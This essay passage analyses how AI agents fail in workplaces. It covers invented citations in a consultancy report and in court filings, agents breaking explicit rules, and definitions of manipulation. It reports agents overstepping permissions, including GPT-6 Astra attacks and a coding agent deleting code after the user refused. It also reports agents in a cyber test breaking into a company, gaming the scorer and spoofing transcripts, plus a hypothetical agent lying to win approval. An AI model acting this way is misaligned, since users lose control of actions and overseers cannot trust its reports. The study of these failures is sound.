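The publication page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report was replaced in October 2025 and again on 3 February 2026. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department on 14 October and refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, about 22%. The Finance Department gave the refund figure in a Senate hearing, and Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) made it public.

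How much the defects mattered is debatable. In a revised companion document, the *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. This may well be true of findings based on the analysis of code. But readers use references to check an argument, and a reader who has found several invented ones cannot tell what else went unverified. The February replacement suggests that even the search prompted by the press coverage missed something, although DEWR does not specify what changed.

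Disclosure did not help much either. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a note in the revised report saying that Deloitte used an AI tool chain hosted by DEWR for "traceability and documentation gaps". The note describes the tool DEWR had approved, but the letter links the faulty citations to the last-minute publishing work.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have a much larger record of invented references, partly because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, typically a fake citation. The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).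 It had 1,398 by early May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

The list has therefore tripled in under ten months. More people are probably filing such material, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for it, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people who represented themselves and 18 concerned lawyers, so the list isn't mainly a record of professional work.

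Some of the lawyers had used professional products. Entries from late April list CoCounsel and the research service LexisNexis as the tools that produced invented cases. This fits the finding by Magesh and colleagues that access to real documents does not guarantee accuracy.

Charlotin distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. The last kind is harder to catch because a clerk who looks up the citation will find the case, and has to read the judgment to discover that it does not support the argument.

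The material sometimes ends up in the decision itself. On 22 April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Two weeks later Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI. These errors came to light because one side in each dispute had a motive to check, which readers of an internal memo seldom have.

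### Research papers and pull requests

A polished document can fail even when nothing in it is invented. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, and each had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to powerful processors. The original papers' human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

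The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to design a method to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them before any reviewer read them.

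Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents even gave up attractive claims that their data did not support. The outputs were defective because the agents misjudged what would answer the question. Each had a helper agent that reviewed its drafts over many rounds. The helper never recommended acceptance and raised several of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they kept the weak design.

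The sample was only two papers. The graders had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or its software. However, the result comes from an exceptionally demanding kind of work.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, output had nearly doubled and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Working longer explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the changes were larger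 than before.

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, since developers should have rejected or undone more code if agents had been producing a flood of bad code. They also warn that these measures miss defects that nobody has traced, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain.

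Merging also became weaker evidence that code was good, because people examined less of it. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from 19% to 84%. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to deal with, so part of the time that code authors saved became work for their coworkers. He and colleagues cite developers elsewhere who describe reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop".

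Differences in feedback may reconcile the two studies. A change to an existing program has to fit code that already works and usually has to pass tests, so an agent gets quick, specific signs of failure. An open research question offers nothing similar. If so, agents' outputs are most dependable where a machine can check them, and a consultancy report is closer to the research paper than to the pull request. This is an inference from two very different settings, and neither study tested it.

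Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how closely people read AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most joint human and AI pull requests without explicit review, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the median project merges almost nothing unreviewed, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The second study calculates a rate for each project first so that a few huge projects cannot dominate the result, which may account for some of the difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a median gap of 8.1 percentage points in human review between AI-assisted and other changes. The gap vanishes after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*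 (2026) finds that changes from four of the five agents studied attract more comments than human changes, even though developers merge them faster. None of these figures measures how many flaws the reviewers found.

### Where an output becomes an action

Suppose the clerk asks the agent for a script that removes duplicate invoices from the ledger. The agent's script treats any two invoices with the same supplier and amount as duplicates. The company pays the same rent every month, so the script would delete eleven of the year's twelve rent invoices.

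Until someone runs the script on the actual ledger, it is only a defective output. The ledger is intact, and anyone who tries the script on a copy will see the problem.

If the agent runs the script, the deletion is an erroneous action. If it wrote the script only to clean the ledger and doesn't deliver it, the deletion is the whole failure. If it also leaves the script for the clerk to use each month, the script is a defective output as well. That matters in practice, because someone who restores the ledger without fixing the script will lose the same invoices again next month. If the clerk runs the script herself instead, the agent's failure is only a defective output, because she did the deleting, even though she relied on the agent's work.

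Wrong advice is hard to classify as either an erroneous action or a defective output. Suppose an agent reads an expired contract and tells a clerk that a supplier gives 5% off for early payment, so she pays the reduced sum. La Malfa and colleagues count this as an erroneous action, even though the agent only produced text and the clerk made the payment. This works for a direct answer to a question, but a long report that ends in a bad recommendation fits both categories. The investigator then has to examine both the document and how the agent interpreted the evidence behind it.

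The three cases also differ in how the harm could have been stopped. Anyone could have tested the unrun script. Once the agent had decided to run it, only a software limit or an approval step could have stopped it. The harm from the bad advice could have been prevented only if the clerk had checked the contract.

Wu's assistant once gave advice of this kind after a system alert entered the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the assistant replied that the user should give a background program full access to the computer's disk. Weeks later, Wu found that a similar permission change was relevant to a real problem elsewhere in the system. The advice was still defective when the assistant gave it, because nothing in the conversation supported it.

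Another of Wu's cases shows that a harmless-looking output can cause problems without a person acting on it. After finishing a task, the assistant saved a note saying so in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The model treated this as a scratch file, but OpenClaw treats any text in it as a signal to start a routine check. During that check, the model's standard reply is a short acknowledgement, which the software removes before delivery. The user's messages received no visible reply for 13 hours. Whether an output is also an action therefore depends partly on what other software does with the file, and an agent may be unable to tell this from the file's name.

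### Does the failure happen between the agent and the worker?

La Malfa and colleagues argue from their scenarios that the typical failure "happens between the agent and the human", and that more accurate models alone will not fix it.

GPT-4o-mini generated 8,356 scenarios, of which 2,558 describe erroneous actions. In 82% of these, the agent either misreads data, context or intent (1,158 scenarios) or gives a wrong recommendation (946). Only 57 scenarios in the whole collection involve fabrication, and they are classed as defective outputs. In 69.5% of the erroneous-action scenarios, the agent augments a worker, who is present and uses its output. From these figures, La Malfa and colleagues infer that the agent's answer is typically consistent with its inputs but wrong for the situation, and that the worker acts on it because the agent sounded confident.

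The first premise shows that few of the scenarios involve an agent inventing information, but misreading information is just as much the agent's own failure. If an agent takes the wrong amount from an invoice, a model that reads invoices better would prevent the error whether or not a clerk is watching. The second premise shows that a worker was there, but not that she could have seen the problem.

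Other figures in the study support this. La Malfa and colleagues also labelled each scenario by where the risk arises, and erroneous actions split almost evenly between human interaction (51%) and the agent's technical capability (45%). The share of augmentation is also less striking because their breakdown by category implies that about 57% of all the scenarios carry that label.

A model also wrote the scenarios, from a prompt about agents' dealings with people, which helps explain why many of them feature a worker. Counts of these scenarios are weak evidence about real offices. Records of real failures show a different mix, with invented citations filling Charlotin's list and fabrication in four of Wu's 22 cases. Those records have the opposite bias, because an invented case is easy to prove and a subtle misreading may never be noticed. Neither source can settle which kind of error is more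 common at work.

A simple calculation gives the conclusion better support. Let *e* be the share of an agent's outputs that contain a serious error, and *c* the share of those errors that the worker catches. The share of outputs with an error that she misses is then *e* × (1 − *c*). If 10% of outputs contain an error and she catches 60% of them, 4% get through. A model that halves the error rate brings this down to 2% if she keeps checking as carefully. But if she comes to trust the agent and catches only 20% of the errors, the figure goes back up to 4%.

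Whether workers do relax in this way is an old question. La Malfa and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that people lose the skills they need in an emergency when a machine normally does the job. Of their own 1,782 scenarios of skill loss, 1,420 describe workers who stop questioning what the agent produces, though these are hypothetical, like the rest of their scenarios.

Evidence from real workplaces answers the question only partly. At Deloitte, trained reviewers caught some of the errors and missed others, but the letter doesn't include numbers for either. The developers whom He and colleagues followed left fewer written comments per change as AI output grew, but each also had twice as much to review, so lack of time explains the decline at least as well as misplaced trust. Wu's user did better than thousands of automatic tests. The graders in the study by Kirgis and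 colleagues spotted the flaws in the agents' papers, but they had spent months working on the same questions, which few people have done when they receive a report.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If workers miss errors because they trust the agent too much, it may help to show them how uncertain each answer is, and La Malfa and colleagues recommend that companies examine how agents communicate uncertainty. But if workers have too much to read, a warning on every answer gives them even more. To measure *c* directly, researchers would have to plant a known number of errors in an agent's work and count how many the workers find. They would need to do this on an ordinary working day, since people told to look for errors will find more.

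## Purposeful actions taken without permission

Suppose the clerk tells her agent to pay the day's invoices but not to release anything over £5,000 until Alice has signed it off. Alice is travelling, and one supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless it receives £6,200 by five o'clock. The agent pays the supplier and reports that it did so without Alice's signature because of the deadline. The agent broke the clerk's rule, but it made no slip, since the amount and the account number are right, and it didn't manipulate her, since it told her exactly what it had done.

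James Reason, who separated slips from mistakes, called this kind of action a violation. In *Human Error* he defined a violation as a deliberate departure from the practices that keep a hazardous system safe, and added that it need not be blameworthy. A technician who skips a safety check to finish before her shift ends means to skip the check but not to cause an accident. If she meant to cause one, Reason would call it sabotage. He judged errors against a person's own intentions and violations against rules that other people had set, so someone can commit a violation while everything goes as she planned.

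An unauthorised action is a forbidden step that serves the agent's task. It is a violation in Reason's sense only if the agent took it knowingly, and it isn't obvious what acting knowingly means for software.

### What "knowingly" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent breaks a rule knowingly if the rule was in the model's input when the agent acted. But the rule's presence there is little evidence of why the agent acted, because the input can run to hundreds of pages in a long session, and one line near the top may hardly affect what the model generates.

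The evidence that an action was purposeful is better if the agent writes beforehand that the step is off limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found examples when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued even though its instructions ruled out everything not listed. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. An agent that believes its target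 isn't real may break a rule without expecting to cause harm.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action, so an investigator also needs to test whether the rule changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent pays without Alice's signature in all 20 runs when it hasn't been given the rule, in two of 20 when it has the rule and no deadline, and in 12 of 20 when it has the rule and the deadline is an hour away. The rule restrains the agent, and the deadline weakens that restraint. This is good evidence that the agent broke the rule knowingly, in a sense that requires no claim about awareness. If the agent paid in all 20 runs under all three conditions, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might never have registered the rule or might always override it. The investigator would then have to rely on the written reasoning.

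### Four explanations for a broken rule

A broken rule can have at least four explanations, and the unauthorised action is a violation in Reason's sense only when the agent gives the goal more weight than the rule. The examples in the table all concern the rule that Alice must approve anything over £5,000.

| Explanation | Example | Record that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost the rule from its context. | The clerk gives the rule at nine. By three, the scaffold has condensed the morning's work into a summary that omits it, and the agent pays a £6,200 invoice. | The model's full input at the moment of payment, with the rule missing |
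| The agent misread the rule. | The agent emails Alice about the invoice and pays it at once, as though she only had to be told. | A plan in the trace that restates the rule wrongly |
| The goal outweighed the rule. | The agent notes that Alice hasn't signed, then pays because the supplier's deadline is at five. | Reasoning that states the rule correctly, and fewer breaches in repeat runs without the deadline |
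| The rule was ambiguous. | A supplier sends two £3,100 invoices for one job. The agent pays both because neither exceeds the limit. | The wording of the rule, and what several colleagues think it requires |

The clerk's chat history is not enough to identify a lost rule, because it still shows the instruction she typed at nine after the model has stopped receiving it. The investigator needs the input that the scaffold sent to the model. That input may include the rule but surround it with so much other text that it has little effect. The investigator could test this by repeating the rule just before the payment step. If the breaches stop, the agent had in practice lost the rule.

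It is also hard to tell whether an agent broke a rule because the rule was ambiguous or because its goal outweighed the rule, since the looser reading is often the one that lets the agent finish. The investigator could ask the same agent, in a fresh session, to list the invoices that need Alice's signature. If it adds the two £3,100 invoices together when making the list but not when paying them, its goal probably influenced how it read the rule.

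One event can involve both a step that nobody approved and a mistake, as the PocketOS deletion did. The agent used a token from an unrelated file. No written rule clearly covered this, although few developers would have thought it acceptable. The agent was also wrong about which data its deletion command would affect.

### Constraint violations and authorisation bypasses in coding agents

Two of Al Hasan and Biswas's labels for coding agents' failures cover broken rules. In a constraint and instruction violation (221 of the 547 incidents), the agent fails to follow an explicit limit or disregards a direct instruction from the user. In an authorisation bypass (100 incidents), the agent gets around access controls, lists of forbidden commands or the limits of its permissions.

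Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 academic papers on the safety of AI-generated code and found that only two dealt with constraint violations and none with authorisation bypasses.

Neither count measures how often agents broke rules knowingly. The definition of a constraint violation covers agents that forgot a limit as well as those that overrode it. Al Hasan and Biswas also use "bypass" for agents that ran commands without the user's confirmation, which could happen because the scaffold failed to ask. The contributing factor they assign most often, a failure to put the user's constraints first, doesn't separate knowing violations from unknowing ones either, because they describe it both as the model favouring its task and as the constraint dropping out of its active context.

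Individual reports can still narrow down the explanation. One developer told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The instruction was clear, so ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, but the agent could have lost the instruction, misread it or overridden it.

In another case, a developer was building a filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames, so the code had to list offensive words. The agent treated the list as prohibited content and asked for permission to change the file. The developer answered "no", and the agent deleted the code anyway. The refusal came just before the deletion, so the agent probably hadn't lost track of it, unless the scaffold failed to pass it on. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the deletion to the model's safety training. If they are right, something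 other than the user's task outweighed her instruction, and the deletion falls slightly outside the definition of an unauthorised action because it did nothing for the task. It still appears from the report to have been a deliberate breach.

Most reported constraint violations arose in bug fixing (125) and in set-up and configuration (90). Al Hasan and Biswas counted 155 unauthorised modifications during bug fixing and conclude that agents that cannot solve a problem tend to change things without permission instead of stopping to ask. The pattern is believable, but an issue tracker can't show how common it is, because a user whose agent stops and asks has no reason to file a complaint.

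### Blind goal pursuit on the desktop

Experiments avoid that problem, since researchers can count the runs that went well. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary desktop through mouse and keyboard commands. They looked for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

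The 90 tasks follow three patterns, with 30 tasks for each. Some tasks look harmless until the agent sees the context. For example, one asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat. Others leave out something important, such as which of two scripts the user wants to run, when one of them deletes every file. The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by letting everybody read and change them.

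Nine models attempted the tasks on isolated virtual machines, with at most 15 steps each. Another model then judged whether the agent had shown blind goal-directedness and whether it had fully carried out the undesired action. On average, agents showed the tendency in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed the tendency least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%.

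These figures don't estimate how often agents behave this way in an office. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, which almost guaranteed a high rate. They checked the judge against human labels on only 48 runs, all from GPT-4.1. It matched 93.75% of the human labels, but about one in eleven of the runs it flagged for blind goal-directedness was a false alarm. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The experiment is more useful for showing how the behaviour changes with the instructions.

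Most of these agents broke no rule. The problem was that they did what the user asked, such as giving open access to confidential files. Shayegani and colleagues also ran the tasks with an added instruction not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. A further version told the agent to pause and reflect before each step. With that version, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. The size of the drop suggests that these models could often recognise the problem when prompted to look for it. The remaining cases are closer to broken rules, because the agents pursued the goal blindly despite being instructed not to.

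Some agents wrote down the objection before acting. With the added instruction, o4-mini wrote that open access to the files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and described the next step "if you still want to proceed". It then took that step without waiting for an answer. Shayegani and colleagues call this a disconnect between thought and action. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in its reasoning that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but that it should proceed because the user had asked. The Claude run fits quite well with the idea that a goal can outweigh a rule. The o4-mini run fits less well, because nothing in the reasoning explains why the agent went ahead. The model may simply have generated a warning and a command that had little to do with each other.

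The OECD's incident monitor also added the research in May 2026, in an entry titled *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit*. The entry's AI-generated text describes "realized harm" and classes the findings as an incident instead of a hazard. That is wrong, because Shayegani and colleagues ran every task in a controlled virtual environment and no real user lost anything.

### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6.1 Astra

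In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit, and an outside contractor investigated the attack and published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part, and in METR's reconstruction they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) likewise describes the attack as part of the agents' research into exploiting the scoring system.

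The agents broke in to get a better score, not because they misunderstood the scope of their tasks. In the full report, METR (2026) illustrates how agents reasoned themselves into joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The wider incident also involved deception, because the agents tried to trick the automated scorer into accepting false solutions. An action can be unauthorised without deceiving anyone, but an agent that will break a rule to get a better score may also use deception to get one.

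The incident also showed that the records used to investigate agents may be unreliable. Agents had looked into tampering with their own transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators who use a transcript to learn why an agent broke a rule therefore need to know whether the agent could have altered it. METR's investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and to ask what "motives" drove the most serious ones.

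OpenAI treats exceeding permission and deceiving users as separate problems. In September 2026 it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and what it calls "scope authorization", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The scope problems were that the model could continue with a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, also has separate headings for obeying restrictions and for avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

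The press reports all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* article and give no rates, so they show how OpenAI distinguishes the two problems but not how often they occurred, separately or together. They do suggest why a model might get worse at staying within its permissions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to trade off persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. If developers train an agent to push through obstacles, it may come to treat a lack of permission as another obstacle. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

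### Whether a broken rule is an error

One could reasonably classify all such acts as erroneous actions. The clerk asked for payments within a limit, so a payment outside it is the wrong result for her, whatever the agent's reasons. Whatever those reasons, someone must also either stop the payment or ask Alice to approve it afterwards. An investigator can usually tell that the agent broke the rule but may never find out why, and two people sorting the same reports by motive could easily disagree.

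Many violations also involve an error of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra went out of scope because it judged an action harmless, it may have been wrong about the harm. The clerk's agent may likewise have underestimated how much Alice's signature matters, if she is the only person who checks large invoices for fraud.

The case against is that the agent did what it set out to do. Its facts were right and its tool call worked, so making it more accurate would not have prevented the payment. Greater capability could even make such acts more damaging. In the desktop experiment, the two smallest models showed blind goal-directedness in 84% and 89% of tasks but completed the undesired action in only 21% and 18%. DeepSeek-R1 completed it in 58%. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that the small models looked safer only because they were less able to finish what they attempted. The two Claude models were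 capable and still had the lowest rates of blind goal-directedness, so more capable models need not be more reckless. But while better models might reduce misread invoices, an employer could wait a long time for them to reduce rule-breaking.

A violation may also produce a result that the user likes. The supplier got its money on time, deliveries continued, and the clerk may well be grateful. If her company records only results that were wrong for the user, it won't record this payment or later ones like it. The company would learn that the agent was making payments without permission only when it paid a fraudulent invoice that Alice would have stopped.

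That is a strong reason to record the broken rule separately from the quality of the result. The company can then add the cause if the evidence supports one. A payment made because the rule was lost or misread is both an unauthorised action and an erroneous one. If the rule was ambiguous, the agent may have done nothing wrong, and whoever wrote the rule should fix it. A payment made because the agent put the deadline ahead of the rule is an unauthorised action even if every figure in it is correct. If the log is missing or the agent could have altered it, the company should record the cause as unknown, because calling the breach an error would assume an explanation without evidence.

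## Manipulative behaviour

The agent that paid £6,200 without Alice's signature left her out of the decision. An agent can also get approval by misleading the person who gives it, and its message may look the same whether it did so on purpose or by mistake.

Suppose two agents prepare orders for a factory. The purchasing manager needs valves by 15 May and will buy them elsewhere if the supplier can't deliver by then. The supplier's table lists a delivery date of 26 May. Both agents write to her, "Delivery is due on 12 May." One, the misreading agent, took the date from the wrong row. The other, the approval-seeking agent, read the right row but gave the false date because the true one would lead her to reject the order. In both cases she approves the order, the valves arrive on 26 May, and the production line stands idle for eleven days.

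The two messages are identical, and so are the losses. The misreading agent took an erroneous action, whereas the approval-seeking agent seems to have manipulated the manager. Whether it did depends on what manipulation is and whether software can act for a reason.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking her, or pressuring her.

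Taken literally, bypassing reason would mean influencing someone without any deliberation on her part, as in popular accounts of subliminal advertising, and very little influence works like that. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the approval-seeking agent, because the manager doesn't know that the agent picked the date for its effect on her. It doesn't fit nagging, a common example of manipulation, because parents whose teenager nags them for a phone can hardly fail to notice it.

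On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind. Robert Noggle set out a version in 1996. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. An agent could therefore trick the manager without saying anything false, by filling its report with accurate warnings about a trivial shortage until she panics and places an order. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account but concedes that it explains many typical cases and avoids counterexamples that undermined the hidden-influence view. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because the parents can give in without believing or feeling anything inappropriate.

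The pressure account starts from cases like nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but agrees for the sake of the relationship. An agent that sent the manager forty reminders in an afternoon would apply similar pressure. The account explains little about the false delivery date. Most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

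Other philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978. The working definition of manipulative behaviour also covers both, but it doesn't explain what tricking and nagging have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions could capture every case. An employer can manage without such a list. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. That feature is easy to identify in the example of the false date.

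### Persuasion, coercion and honest misinformation

An agent that helps people make decisions will influence them constantly, mostly in ways that nobody minds. The purchasing case shows how manipulation differs from erroneous actions and defective outputs.

| Kind of influence | Example | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | The agent gives the true date and argues that the lower price justifies the wait. | The manager gets accurate reasons and can weigh them. |
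| Manipulation | The agent gives a false date because the true one would cost it the approval. | The agent gets the approval by corrupting her judgement. |
| Coercion | The agent locks her out of the ordering system until she approves. | Her judgement is intact, but she has no acceptable alternative. |
| Honest misinformation | The agent misreads the table and passes on the wrong date. | Her judgement suffers, but the agent did not aim at that. |

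Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator need not cause a false belief. In their example, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells her about real, recent crashes. An agent recommending a supplier could do the same by listing a rival's three late deliveries and leaving out the recommended supplier's nine. A reviewer who checks each statement for accuracy would find no errors.

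An appeal to emotion is also not enough to show that behaviour is manipulative. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put people off smoking without telling them anything new, but they are not obviously manipulative, because fear is a reasonable response to the danger.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion and coercion from manipulation by whether the person is aware of the influence. Someone who is aware of it has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. This makes the forty reminders coercion, which seems too strong, because the manager could ignore them. How much choice she had left is a better guide to whether she was coerced.

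Honest misinformation, meaning falsehoods that were not produced to achieve some end, can do as much damage as lies. The invented references in Deloitte's report misled a government department, although nothing suggests that the tools produced them to mislead it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Most philosophical accounts are about human manipulators. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the literature for ideas that could apply to AI systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone, and arrived at four criteria.

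An **incentive** exists if influencing people increases the reward that the system receives during training. If a developer rewards a purchasing agent for each approved order, the agent receives the same reward whether it wins approval with a true date or a false one. Carroll and colleagues mention language models as a possible example. Developers often train these models on human raters' approval, and raters may prefer answers that sound authoritative even when the answers are wrong. But an incentive is not enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to exploit it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a model can pick up manipulative language by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

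Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They include intent to rule out accidents. For example, a system trying random actions during training might once send a covert and harmful message that happens to earn a reward, and few people would call that manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on interpreting the European Union's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques, likewise uses intent to separate chance effects from a systematic pattern.

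**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is hard to say how much she has to know for the attempt not to count as covert. The manager knows that an agent wrote the message, but she may not know how its developer trained it, and she certainly doesn't know that the agent chose the date to win her approval. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

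**Harm** is a good reason to worry about manipulation, but it is a poor way to identify it because manipulation may do no harm. On one proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. With the true date, the manager would have bought from another supplier and kept the line running, so the message harmed her. If the other supplier had gone bankrupt on 14 May, the same false date might have done her no harm, but the agent would still have taken the decision away from her.

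The two purchasing agents differ almost entirely in intent. They cause the same harm, and if the same developer trained both on approved orders, they had the same incentive. In both cases the manager doesn't know that the date is wrong, and she can't tell whether the agent is covertly trying to influence her without knowing why it wrote that date.

### The argument that agents cannot manipulate

A sceptic can turn this into an argument against the whole category:

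1. Manipulation requires intent.
2. AI agents have no intentions.
3. Therefore AI agents cannot manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

The premise that manipulation requires intent matches ordinary usage, since people usually withdraw the charge when they learn that someone misled them by accident. It is also part of prominent theories, such as Noggle's account, which defines manipulative acts as ones that intentionally influence a person's attitudes. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes this account as the most significant of its kind.

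It is less clear how much intent manipulation requires. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about the means, and that he may not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan never consciously intends this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that small children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions. These cases count against requiring a conscious plan to mislead, but they don't remove intent altogether, because Baron's manipulator still has an aim.

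Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to her. This would cover a purchasing agent that has learned from a manager's past approvals to write early delivery dates, whatever dates the supplier's table contains. The agent would count as manipulative even though it has no plan to deceive the manager.

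Klenk's account has two problems. First, "disregard" sounds like an attitude, so a sceptic can ask how software could have it. One answer is to attribute the carelessness to the designer, who rewarded approvals without rewarding accuracy. That makes sense of the word, but then the human is at fault and the agent is more like a badly designed form. Second, a definition based on carelessness could also count a lot of sloppy writing as manipulation.

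### A definition of intention that behaviour can meet

The premise that agents have no intentions is true if intentions require consciousness and agents lack it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) avoids the question of consciousness by defining intention through the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, a gardener waters her plants with the intention of making them grow if she would no longer want to water them were they certain to grow anyway.

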